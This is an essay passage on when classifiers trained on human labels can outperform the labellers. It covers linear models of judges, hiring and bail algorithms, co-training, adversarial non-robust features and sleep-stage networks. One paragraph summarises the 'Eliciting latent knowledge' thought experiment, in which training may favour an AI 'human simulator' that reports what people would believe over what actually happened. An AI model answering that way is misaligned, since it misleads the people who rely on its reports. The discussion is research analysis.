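With 86 patients, the average lead was still 0.02. As an extreme test, he also fitted 11 weights to only 33 patients from the largest clinic sample, for which the psychologists had been most accurate. The models were more accurate than the psychologists in 62 per cent of those comparisons. A psychologist could therefore rate about a hundred patients and use a formula for the rest, which would probably be slightly more accurate. Averaging the ratings of 29 psychologists would improve accuracy more, but all 29 would have to rate every patient.

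### Weights chosen at random

The usual explanation of these results was that a model captures a professional's expertise and leaves out the inconsistency in how they apply it. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, points out that beating the professional is not enough to show this, because any fixed formula is perfectly consistent. If the weights derived from the professional's judgements contain expertise, they should also do better than weights from another source.

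Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan had tried random weights. They put all the variables on a common scale, decided in advance whether each one should count for or against the outcome, and then drew the size of every weight at random, 10,000 times for each of five studies. They also tried giving every variable the same weight. The figures are correlations with the truth, averaged over judges or formulas where there were several.

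| What people had to predict | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to the truth, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's patients) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students there | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
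| Later staff ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of an ellipse under an invented rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The model beat the judge in all five studies. But random weights did better than the judge's weights in three of them, and equal weights did better in all five. On Goldberg's patients, only 5 of the 29 psychologists were more accurate than the formula with equal weights.

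This works because the exact weights matter less than one might expect. Suppose two unrelated test scores, X and Y, are on the same scale. One admissions officer counts Y double and another counts X double. Their totals, X + 2Y and 2X + Y, have a correlation of 0.80, and the correlation is higher if the scores tend to rise together. Nearly any set of weights ranks the applicants similarly as long as each weight has the right sign.

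So the model of the judge captures some expertise, but very little of it is in the weights. Dawes argues that experts know which features matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but are bad at combining them. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a regression on the recorded features did, although that regression, unlike a model of the judge, was fitted to survival times.

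The equal-weight formula was not fitted to anyone's labels. It relied only on the prior assumption that every variable counts equally and in its known direction, yet it beat the professionals. In three of the four studies that allow the comparison, it also beat weights fitted to the true outcomes, because small samples make fitted weights unreliable. A good prior can therefore give more accurate predictions than a person's judgement or a model fitted to a limited amount of correct data. People had chosen all the variables beforehand, though, so the formula did not identify any new cues.

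Dawes expects such formulas to work when a higher value of each variable is evidence for the same outcome, whatever the values of the other variables. This is roughly true of exam results but not of the pixels in a photograph, because a brighter pixel may be part of a white dog or of the snow behind a black dog.

Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that models of judges outperform the judges themselves. In 1976, Libby gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly and their models 72 per cent, and 77 per cent of the officers beat their own model. Many of the ratios had a few extreme values, which can dominate a weighted sum. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios and reanalysed the data, 72 per cent of the models beat their officer.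 The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 per cent of the firms correctly.

### Screening job applications

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment with a much larger model. A company hiring software engineers trained the model on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years. Each application was described by more than a million variables, mostly counts of words in the CV. The training label was whether the applicant had received a job offer.

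An applicant got an offer only if a screener chose them for an interview and the employees who interviewed them then approved. The model therefore reflects more than the screener's judgement, because the labels for interviewed applicants also include a later decision by people who had learned more about them.

The model scored about 40,000 new applications and gave roughly 800 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of an offer. The company chose half of these at random and gave those applicants an interview without human screening. The other half went through the usual screening. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment, so nobody could favour the model's choices.

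Human screeners would have interviewed about half of the 800 applicants anyway, and about a fifth withdrew. The remaining 30 per cent are the informative group, because the model approved them and the screeners would have rejected them. Of those who were interviewed, 37 per cent passed. According to Cowgill, they were 14 per cent more likely to pass than applicants that both the model and the screeners liked. Those the company hired also added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines of code per day. Lines of code are a crude measure of a programmer's work, but they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the applicant.

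Random error is more useful in Cowgill's explanation than in Goldberg's study. Suppose a strong applicant would pass an interview 60 per cent of the time and a weak one 20 per cent. A screener who can interview only one of them usually prefers the weak one, but picks the strong one on a whim 30 per cent of the time. Then 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 per cent of such pairs end in an offer to the strong applicant, and 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 per cent in an offer to the weak one. A model that predicts offers will therefore always rank the strong applicant higher, correcting the screener's bias.

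If the screener is less erratic and picks the strong applicant only 20 per cent of the time, the figures are 12 and 16 per cent. The model will then always choose the weak applicant, so it does worse than the screener.

The correction depends on the interview results. If the labels recorded only whom the screener had picked, they would favour the weak applicant by 70 per cent to 30 in the first case, and a model fitted to them would always choose that applicant. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for learning from human decisions and their outcomes than for learning from the decisions alone.

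The study also has gaps. The introduction attributes the strongest effects to unusual applicants whom screeners had judged inconsistently, but the section headed "Role of Noise" is empty. Some comparisons with applicants whom only the humans chose have a placeholder instead of a figure. Three years later, Cowgill (2023) still listed the study as a working paper in his curriculum vitae.

Two of its findings fit the older research. A simple linear formula with a few variables could reproduce 70 to 90 per cent of the model's benefit, though Cowgill thinks finding that formula may be impossible without building the large model first. The human screeners' ratings also added nothing when he combined them with the model's score to predict who would pass the interview.

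### Judges and bail

In the United States, a judge decides whether a defendant awaits trial in jail or at home, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Goldberg's method would replace the judge with a "predicted judge", a model fitted to judges' past decisions that treats similar defendants alike. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) explain in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that comparing judges with an algorithm is difficult here because the records show whether a defendant committed a crime only if a judge released that defendant.

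Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants. A statistical model of the judge's decisions would also release 70, but it would jail ten people the judge released and release ten the judge jailed. The records show how the first ten behaved, but nobody knows what the second ten would have done. Goldberg had a diagnosis for every patient, and Cowgill's company interviewed people its screeners would have rejected, but a court can't easily release people at random to see what happens.

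*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 per cent of the judges it studied did worse than an algorithm when they used their discretion to overrule its recommendations. The algorithm was not a model of the judges' own decisions, but the study bears on the term containing C in Goldberg's equation, because a person can beat a formula only if their departures from it carry some valid information.

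## How could labels teach a classifier a cue that the labellers did not use?

Voting and models of the judge both make better use of cues that people already respond to. To recognise a dog that nearly everybody misses, a classifier would have to learn a cue that did not influence its labels. This seems impossible if the classifier has unlimited data and can see whatever the labellers respond to. The short argument for this is valid, but its assumptions do not always hold.

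Let Y be the truth and L the label. A is the cue that the labellers use, such as ears and a muzzle, and B is a cue they ignore, such as a pattern in the fur that is too subtle for anyone to notice. Suppose L depends only on A and on random slips. Among photographs with the same A, the label then has nothing further to do with B:

P(L | A, B) = P(L | A).

The fur pattern (B) still predicts the labels fairly well by itself, because dogs tend to have both the ears and the fur. But among photographs that show ears and a muzzle (A), people answer "dog" equally often with or without the fur pattern. The training penalty is smallest when the classifier's probabilities match the shares of the labels, so with unlimited data, a classifier that sees both cues ends up with probabilities that depend only on A.

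### Two cues, one of them ignored

Suppose half of 1,000 photographs show dogs. Cue A gives the right answer for 80 per cent of the photographs and cue B for 95 per cent, and their errors are independent given the true answer. The labellers use only cue A to label every photograph.

| Cue A | Cue B | Photographs | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 760 | right |
| right | wrong | 40 | right |
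| wrong | right | 190 | wrong |
| wrong | wrong | 10 | wrong |

A classifier that copies the labellers matches all 1,000 labels and classifies 800 photographs correctly. A classifier that uses only B classifies 950 correctly but matches only 770 labels, from the 760 photographs where both cues are right and the 10 where both are wrong.

Training on these labels favours the copy, and a developer who compared the two classifiers on new photographs labelled by the same people would favour it too. Random slips by the labellers narrow the gap in agreement with the labels but don't reverse it. If the labellers also gave the opposite answer by accident one time in ten, the copy would match 90 per cent of the labels and the classifier using B would match about 72 per cent.

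Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the same problem in a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond. People watch videos of the vault and label whether the diamond is still there, and developers train the AI to answer the same question. It might become a "direct translator", which answers from its own understanding of what happened in the vault, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. If people ever mislabel a video, training favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake. If they never do, both fit the labels perfectly, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would produce.

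The independence argument relies on four assumptions, and a classifier may learn to use B if any of them fails.

| Assumption | How B can gain influence if it fails |
|---|---|
| The classifier can see A and learn it easily | B may be the best predictor of the labels that the classifier has |
| The training pictures cover the cases that matter later | Several rules may fit the labels equally well, so the prior decides between them |
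| The data are unlimited | A prior that favours B can outweigh a small number of labels |
| The labellers ignore B completely | The labels themselves contain traces of B |

### When the classifier cannot see what the labellers saw

Labels based on one cue can teach a classifier another cue if the first is hidden from it. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, proved a result of this kind while looking for a way to classify web pages with few hand-labelled examples. A web page has two "views", the words on the page and the words in links to it from other pages. In co-training, a classifier for each view labels new pages, and these labels help to train the classifier for the other view.

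The core of the proof carries over to photographs. Let α be the share of dogs that the labellers miss, and β the share of other photographs that they call dogs. Assume that A and B are independent once the truth is fixed. The labellers' error rates are then the same whatever the fur looks like. Take all the photographs with a particular fur pattern b, and let t be the share of them that really show dogs. The labellers call 1 − α of those dogs "dog", and they also call β of the remaining photographs "dog", so

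P(L = dog | b) = (1 − α)t + β(1 − t) = β + (1 − α − β)t.

If α + β is less than 1, the multiplier of t is positive, so fur patterns that more often belong to dogs also get more "dog" labels. A classifier that sees only B can therefore learn from these labels which patterns indicate a dog. The condition is easy to meet because it requires only that a photograph labelled "dog" be more likely to show a dog than a photograph picked at random.

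In the two-cue example, α and β are both 0.2. Where the fur pattern indicates a dog, t is 0.95, and 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 77 per cent of the labels are "dog". Where it doesn't, t is 0.05 and the figure is 23 per cent. A classifier that predicts the majority label will therefore follow B and be right 95 per cent of the time. The same labels earlier produced a classifier that was right 80 per cent of the time, and the only change is that A is no longer an input.

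The majority label can still be wrong if the labellers make one kind of mistake more often than the other. The earlier smear, for example, had a 60 per cent chance of being a dog but was labelled "dog" only 44 per cent of the time. Blum and Mitchell solve this by changing some labels at random to make the two error rates equal. If a developer changes a fifth of the "no dog" labels to "dog", the share of dogs that are missed falls from 30 to 24 per cent, and the share of other images labelled "dog" rises from 5 to 24 per cent. The smear is then labelled "dog" 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 55 per cent of the time, so the majority label is correct.

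The developer will rarely know α and β, so Blum and Mitchell train many classifiers with different numbers of changed labels and test each on fresh labels. For each one, they add the share of "no dog" labels it contradicts to the share of "dog" labels it contradicts, and they keep the classifier with the smallest total. They show that this total rises and falls with the sum of the classifier's two true error rates, so the developer can choose well without seeing any correct answers.

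The task in their experiment was to find course home pages among 1,051 pages from the websites of four university computer science departments. Two classifiers, one for each view, started with 12 hand-labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the page it rated most likely to be a course home page and the three it rated least likely, and both then trained on the enlarged set. The figures are error rates on 263 other pages, averaged over five runs.

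| Classifier | Trained on the 12 pages only | After co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Words in links | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

The page classifier ended with about half the error rate of the link classifier, although the link classifier had supplied about half of the added labels. This is roughly what the theorem predicts. But each classifier labelled only the pages it classified with the most confidence, so the added labels were probably more accurate than these error rates imply, and some of them came from the page classifier itself. Blum and Mitchell caution that they tested only one dataset and one category.

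They also doubted that the two views are independent once the category is fixed. If they were, a program could sort unlabelled pages into the right two groups almost unaided and would need only a slight hint about which group was which, which seemed implausibly easy. A second theorem still requires independence but allows the two views to imply different answers for some pages. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) also assumes independence but does not require each view to fully determine the answer.

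Photographs could easily violate this assumption. Suppose B also reveals the animal's size, and labellers miss 10 per cent of large dogs but 70 per cent of small ones. Most small dogs then have the label "no dog", and a classifier that sees only B will learn to give them that label.

### Seeing the labellers' cue imperfectly

An image classifier usually receives the same picture as the labellers, so A is rarely completely hidden from it. Blum and Mitchell suggest television broadcasts as another use for co-training, with one classifier recognising the US president's face and another his voice. If the labeller heard the voice but the classifier received only silent frames, the label would be based on a cue hidden from the classifier. With photographs, it's more likely that A is in the classifier's input but the classifier detects it less accurately than people do.

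Suppose, in the two-cue example, that the classifier reads A as the labellers do on a share m of the photographs, and that the disagreements are random. B matches 77 per cent of the labels. When the classifier's readings of A and B conflict, it therefore matches more labels by following B if m is below 77 per cent, and by following its reading of A if m is above 77 per cent.

| Agreement with the labellers' reading of A | Cue the classifier follows | Accuracy against the truth |
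|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | B | 95 per cent |
| just under 77 per cent | B | 95 per cent |
| just over 77 per cent | A | 66 per cent |
| 90 per cent | A | 74 per cent |
| 100 per cent | A | 80 per cent |

A classifier can thus become much less accurate as it gets better at recognising what people look for. It never regains the lost accuracy, because even a classifier that recognises A perfectly is right only 80 per cent of the time.

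Some classifiers receive A in full but cannot easily express the labellers' rule. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe a crude rule that labels film reviews as positive if they contain "incredible" more often than "horrible", and as negative if the reverse is true. A classifier that receives a count of every word can give all its weight to those two words, as the independence argument predicts. Lang and colleagues instead used a network that turns each review into numbers describing its content, and fitted a simple classifier to those numbers, which could not reproduce the rule exactly. Among the reviews that the rule had labelled, this classifier made fewer errors than the rule on the negative ones (about 4 per cent against 11 per cent) but slightly more on the positive ones (about 35 per cent against 33 per cent).

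### Clear pictures in training, blurred pictures later

Cunningham's dog classifier is superhuman mainly because the photographs that people label differ from the later ones. People label clear photographs, almost always correctly, but the later photographs are blurred, so cue A may be missing from them while cue B remains.

A is 1 if the ears and muzzle indicate a dog, −1 if they indicate something else, and 0 if the blur has removed them. B, the cue the labellers did not use, is 1 if it indicates a dog and −1 if it indicates something else. A classifier could answer according to A and guess when A is 0. Alternatively, it could calculate A + 0.1 × B and answer "dog" if the total is positive. This second rule also follows A whenever A is present, because 0.1 × B is too small to change the sign of the total. Both rules therefore give the same answer for every clear photograph, so more labels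 on clear photographs would not show which is better. If B is still right 95 per cent of the time in blurred photographs, the first rule is right for about half of them and the second for about 95 per cent.

The independence argument holds for the clear photographs, but what a classifier does when A is missing depends on the learner's prior. A linear regression fitted to the labels on clear photographs gives A all the weight and B none, so it can only guess when A is missing. Naive Bayes, which Blum and Mitchell used for their web pages, estimates the connection between each cue and the label separately and multiplies the results. It would learn from the same photographs that the fur pattern goes with "dog" 95 per cent of the time, and could rely on that when the ears were missing.

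Theories of how a strong model learns from a weaker one contain a similar mechanism. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024), the strong model learns a difficult pattern from examples that also contain an easy one. But *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) gives a mixed answer for training data with misleading correlations.

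The blur has to remove A but leave B visible. A fine pattern in the fur would probably vanish before the outline of the ears, so the animal's overall proportions or stance might be a better candidate for B. B also has to be as strongly associated with dogs in the blurred photographs as it was in the clear ones.

It also matters that the training set contains no labelled blurred photographs. Suppose people had labelled some, tossing a coin whenever they could not see A. Half of those photographs would be labelled "dog" whatever B was. With enough of them, a flexible classifier would learn to ignore B when A is missing, even though B would have given it the right answer 95 per cent of the time.

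### Cunningham's model with two weights

A small model in Cunningham's post shows the effects of both a different prior and human guesses. Each question consists of several inputs, each either 1 or −1, and its answer is the sum of those inputs multiplied by unknown weights. A person sees the true answers to some questions, estimates the weights, and writes down questions with answers. The computer then estimates the weights from what the person wrote. Both start with a prior that each weight is probably close to zero, and a larger prior variance means that a weight is more likely to be far from zero.

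Take two weights and a single observed answer, a, to the question whose inputs are 1 and 1. The observation fixes the sum of the weights but not how to divide it between them. If the learner has no prior reason to think the two weights are related, the best estimates are

w₁ = a × σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) and w₂ = a × σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²),

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the prior variances. The learner gives more of the credit to the input it already expected to matter more.

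Suppose the true weights are 1 and 0, so the answer to the first question is 1. The human has equal prior variances and estimates weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The computer has prior variances of 9 and 1 and estimates weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Both answer the first question correctly, but they disagree about a new question with inputs 1 and −1.

| | First weight | Second weight | Answer for inputs 1 and 1 | Answer for inputs 1 and −1 |
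|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Human | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Computer, given the first answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Computer, also given the human's answer to the new question | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The computer learned only from an answer the human supplied, but its answer to the new question is much closer to the truth. This advantage comes entirely from its prior. Cunningham shows that if both had started with the same prior and the human had recorded every observation, the computer would have imitated the human perfectly. A different prior can also make the computer less accurate than the human. If the true weights had been 0 and 1, the correct answer to the new question would have been −1, and the computer's answer of 0.8 would have been further off than the human's 0.

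In the last row of the table, the human also writes down a guess for the new question, and the guess is wrong. The computer now has two equations, w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ = 0. Only w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 satisfies both, so the prior no longer has any influence and the computer loses its whole advantage.

A computer that allows for errors in the human's answers would keep a little of it. Cunningham gives a formula for this case. With an assumed error variance of 1, the computer's answer to the new question is 0.73 before it receives the human's guess and 0.14 afterwards. Repeating the same pair of answers would bring the computer's answer ever closer to 0.

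Cunningham concludes that the computer generally benefits when people write only about what they have observed. He conjectures that if two people with different knowledge each answered every question, the computer would learn the average of their weights and do worse than each person on the questions that person had investigated. Paid labellers may similarly have to label every picture they receive. If they could skip pictures they were unsure about, the training set would have fewer wrong labels and the classifier would rely more on its prior, which helps only if the prior is good.

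### When labels overrule the prior

The same method shows how many labels it takes to overcome a prior that favours B. In the two-cue example, each cue and each label is 1 for "dog" and −1 for "no dog", and a learner estimates one weight for each cue. The prior variance of the weight is 0.01 for A and 1 for B, which makes a large weight much more likely for B, and the assumed error variance in the labels is 1. The weights below are for training sets with the average mix of photographs.

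| Labelled photographs | Weight of A | Weight of B | Cue that decides conflicts | Accuracy against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.39 | B | 95 per cent |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.31 | A | 80 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.07 | A | 80 per cent |

The learner switches from B to A at about 75 photographs. Until then, it gives most of the probability to the fur pattern as the explanation for the labels, because that explanation started with a higher probability and fits 77 per cent of them. After that, the photographs in which the cues conflict outweigh the prior, because their labels always match A. More labels of the same kind therefore make this learner less accurate but better at predicting labels.

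In a large neural network, design and earlier training can have a similar effect to such variances, which nobody sets by hand. A network that already distinguishes fur patterns well but has not learned what ears look like could connect the word "dog" with the fur after a few examples. Whether it kept using the fur would depend on how often the labels contradicted that cue and how long the developer continued training.

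### Cues that labellers use without knowing it

People may also respond to B without being able to say so. Radiologists provide an example. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) tested 23 radiologists on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*. Some of the mammograms had seemed normal at the time but came from women who were diagnosed with breast cancer at a later screening. The "gist" in the title is an immediate impression that something is abnormal.

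Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, also found that radiologists judged mammograms better than chance and better than untrained people did, but described the gist signal as weak. The mammograms included earlier ones with no identifiable abnormality. According to *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, one hypothesis is that radiologists respond to the texture of the whole breast, which may differ in women at higher risk of cancer.

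If a cue has even a slight influence on the labels, the independence argument no longer applies, and voting can amplify that influence. Suppose A is missing from some blurred photographs and people think they are guessing, but 55 per cent of their guesses agree with B. B is right 95 per cent of the time, so a single labeller is right 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 54.5 per cent of the time. The majority of three labellers is right about 57 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on thousands of these photographs can learn that the label "dog" is slightly more common when the fur pattern is present. If it always gives the more common label, its answer will always agree with B and will be right about 95 per cent of the time.

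The cue's influence on the labellers has to be strong enough to change the majority answer. Suppose A is visible and indicates "no dog", while B indicates a dog and leads people to answer "dog" one time in ten. The most common label is still "no dog", so the classifier gives the wrong answer. But it assigns such photographs a 10 per cent chance of showing a dog, and almost no chance to photographs where both cues indicate "no dog". A developer could use that difference to pick out photographs for a second look, but would need some correct answers to know where to set the threshold.

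It is also unclear how much of the gist signal reaches the labels that developers use for training. The radiologists in these experiments judged whether an image seemed abnormal. In the original screenings, radiologists had reported the same kind of image as normal. A classifier trained on those reports would learn from the radiologists' final decisions, whatever their first impressions had been.

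## Do trained classifiers rely on cues that people cannot see?

Image classifiers do seem to rely on cues that people cannot see. The main evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes computed to make a classifier answer wrongly. For example, a photograph still looks like a dog to people, but the classifier calls it a frog. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these errors, which many researchers regarded as malfunctions, occur because the changes add real signs of a frog that networks have learned to use and people don't notice.

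### Photographs whose labels look wrong

Their test started with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a target class and altered the pixels in 100 small steps, each chosen to make the network more confident that the photograph belonged to that class. They capped the total change at 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over a photograph's 3,072 values would move each one by 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009, less than one per cent of its range.

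They then labelled each altered photograph with its target class. In one version of the new training set, they chose the targets at random, so about one label in ten still looked right by chance. In the other, they labelled every photograph with the class after its original one in CIFAR-10's list. They labelled every dog "frog", for example, so every label in the set would have looked wrong to a person.

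Finally, they trained a new network on each set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their original labels. They repeated this with a restricted version of ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine kinds of animal.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
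| Altered, with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row gives the strongest evidence. The new network got 43.7 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs right, while guessing would get 10 per cent. A network that relied only on what people see would have learned to call dogs frogs, and would have got nearly every ordinary photograph wrong. The changes also can't have exploited only a quirk of the first network, because the new network would then have learned to recognise that quirk, which ordinary photographs of frogs don't contain.

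The ImageNet figures should be compared with a different baseline, because 118 of the 203 original classes in the restricted version are kinds of dog. If each class supplies equally many test photographs, a program that always answered "dog" would score about 58 per cent, not far below 64.4 per cent. However, the training labels gave the network no reason to always answer "dog", since most of them named the class that comes after dogs.

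Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on next-class photographs. The designs that learned most from these photographs were also fooled most often by images altered to deceive the original network. This suggests that different networks learn many of the same cues from the data.

Ordinary networks rely heavily on these cues. When the team altered the CIFAR-10 test photographs within the same limit of 0.5, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 95 per cent to zero. A network trained to withstand such changes still got 71 per cent of the altered photographs right, but it scored only 90.8 per cent on unaltered ones, about four percentage points below the ordinary network. That gap roughly indicates how much accuracy the fragile cues add, though this kind of training may also lower accuracy for other reasons.

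### What counts as a fragile cue

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two answers. Let y be 1 for a dog and −1 for anything else, and let f(x) be the value of some cue in photograph x, scaled to average zero. The cue is useful if the average of

y × f(x)

is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every photograph.

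Suppose a cue based on the ears is 1 for dogs and −1 for everything else, and no permitted change can move it by more than 0.2. Its worst-case average is 0.8, so it is robust. Another cue, based on faint differences between neighbouring pixels, might have the same values in ordinary photographs, but a permitted change could move it by 3. Its worst-case average is then −2, which makes it a "non-robust feature". Ordinary training rewards only correct answers on unaltered photographs, so it does not favour the ear cue over the pixel cue.

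This definition is based on the size of a change, not on what people can see. It seems reasonable to infer that people can't see the non-robust cues, because people still recognise the original animal after the change. But the definition also allows for cues that are both fragile and visible.

### Replies and re-examinations

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects comments on the Ilyas team's paper, with the team's replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Gabriel Goh showed that the alterations can also carry faint traces of the target's visible signs, which could give a network some accuracy when the targets are random. Ilyas's team replied that the next-class set controls for this, because its visible signs strongly indicate the wrong answer. The next-class result of 43.7 per cent is therefore safer to rely on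 than the random-target result of 63.3 per cent.

In a separate comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) questioned the definition. If someone adds a large amount of meaningless pixel noise to the ear cue, the sum still predicts dogs a little, and a small change can reverse it. The sum then counts as useful and non-robust, although all its information comes from the ears. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but answer that such cues could not explain their results, because a new network would learn nothing about ordinary photographs from altered noise.

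In a third reply, Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples are malfunctions, which Ilyas's team had not denied. He constructed alterations that did not carry over to other networks, and a new network could not learn to classify well from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on this distinction and uses the term "adversarial bugs" only for alterations that exploit blind spots in one network's parameters without adding or removing any feature of the data. Such bugs can exist alongside predictive cues.

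*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) raises the most important objection for the dog classifier. It proposes that many non-robust cues are small, highly predictive parts of things that people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. On this view, a network that relies on a few pixels of nose is using a familiar sign of dogs in more detail than people do, rather than a new sign. That could still help on a photograph where little else is visible. We can't tell from the accuracies in the table how many of the cues are of this kind.

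*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the cues should not be called features. It tests whether they are also useful to networks that learn by methods other than matching labels. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), it concludes that they are shortcuts, useful only in supervised training. Training a classifier on human labels is supervised, so the cues are still relevant here even if they are only shortcuts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause of adversarial examples, which is that a network represents more features than it has separate units for, so the features interfere with one another. Such an explanation still has to account for why a second network can learn to classify ordinary photographs by training on altered ones.

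*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the same basic design to medicine. It trains networks on relabelled medical images that would look unaltered but mislabelled to a radiologist, and tests them on original images from five collections. It checks whether the networks do better than guessing, which would show that a cue carries some information but not that it would make a classifier more accurate than a specialist. *Natural Jammers* examines whether non-robust cues mislead classifiers on unaltered natural photographs.

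### Sleep stages with probabilities attached

A program relabelled the photographs, so a study of sleep, in which people wrote the labels, shows more directly what a network can learn from human labels. In a sleep clinic, sensors record a patient's brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone overnight. A technician then assigns each 30-second stretch of the recording to one of five stages: waking, three depths of ordinary sleep called N1, N2 and N3, and REM sleep, in which most vivid dreams occur. Earlier research put average agreement between technicians at about 83 per cent overall, but only 63 per cent for N1.

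In *Neural network analysis of sleep stages enables efficient diagnosis of narcolepsy*, Stephansen, Olesen and colleagues (2018) trained networks on nearly 2,800 sleep recordings that technicians had scored. They tested the networks on 70 other recordings, all of women, that six technicians had each scored independently. To compare a technician with the networks fairly, they scored both against the majority view of the other five technicians.

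| Technician left out | Technician's agreement with the other five | Network's agreement with the same five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.3% | 85.1% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| 3 | 69.0% | 86.5% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 84.3% |
| 5 | 77.8% | 85.6% |
| 6 | 72.9% | 87.0% |

The best combination of networks matched the consensus of all six technicians 87 per cent of the time, or 94 per cent when segments on which the technicians agreed counted for more. On another 150 segments, scored by more than 5,000 technicians, agreement among the technicians was 90 per cent and the networks matched the consensus on 95 per cent.

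Because the answer key was a consensus, the network could not have earned credit for being right where most technicians were wrong. Its lead is consistent with averaging out random errors. Its measured accuracy also rose as Stephansen and colleagues added technicians to the key, which fits that explanation.

### From mixed stages to narcolepsy

A technician has to choose one stage even when a segment falls between two. Under the scoring rules, a segment with 18 per cent slow brain waves is N2 and one with 20 per cent is N3. The network instead gives a probability for each stage, and Stephansen and colleagues call a full night of these probabilities a hypnodensity graph. The network can learn these probabilities from how often technicians chose each stage for similar segments, even though each training label names a single stage.

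Human scoring can also convey this extra information. The paper says only non-human scoring can, but it includes a graph of the same type made by pooling the six technicians' labels. Routine scoring misses the disagreement that several technicians would have shown, and few clinics pay six people to score each night.

Type 1 narcolepsy is a disease in which patients lose the brain cells that produce hypocretin, a substance that helps to keep people awake. Sleep and waking mix, so a patient may be awake but paralysed as in REM sleep. Stephansen and colleagues expected the mixing to appear in the probabilities, and built measures of it. For waking (W), N2 and REM, one measure adds up three products for each segment:

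p(W) × p(N2) + p(W) × p(REM) + p(N2) × p(REM).

If the network assigns a probability of 90 per cent to wakefulness and 5 per cent to each of the other two stages, the total is about 0.09. If it assigns a third to each of the three stages, the total is 0.33. The most useful measure was how long the running sum of these totals took to reach 5 per cent of its value for the whole night. A short time means that the stages were mixed soon after the recording began.

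An automatic procedure kept 38 of 481 candidate measures. Some of the 38 were already familiar to doctors, such as reaching REM sleep unusually early. The team then trained a second type of classifier on doctors' diagnoses to separate type 1 narcolepsy from everything else. The doctors had based these diagnoses on symptoms, a daytime nap test and, for some patients, the hypocretin level in spinal fluid. The technicians' stage labels did not indicate who had narcolepsy.

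| Group of patients | Narcolepsy cases detected | Other people correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test recordings | 91% | 96% |
| French and Chinese patients, new to the classifier | 93% | 91% |
| Patients with unexplained sleepiness | 90% | 92% |

Adding a blood test for a gene variant that nearly all such patients carry raised the share of people correctly cleared in the held-out test to 99 per cent, and the combination detected 90 per cent of cases. The usual nap test, which takes a night and most of the next day, detected 93 per cent of cases and cleared 99 per cent of healthy people in a large earlier study.

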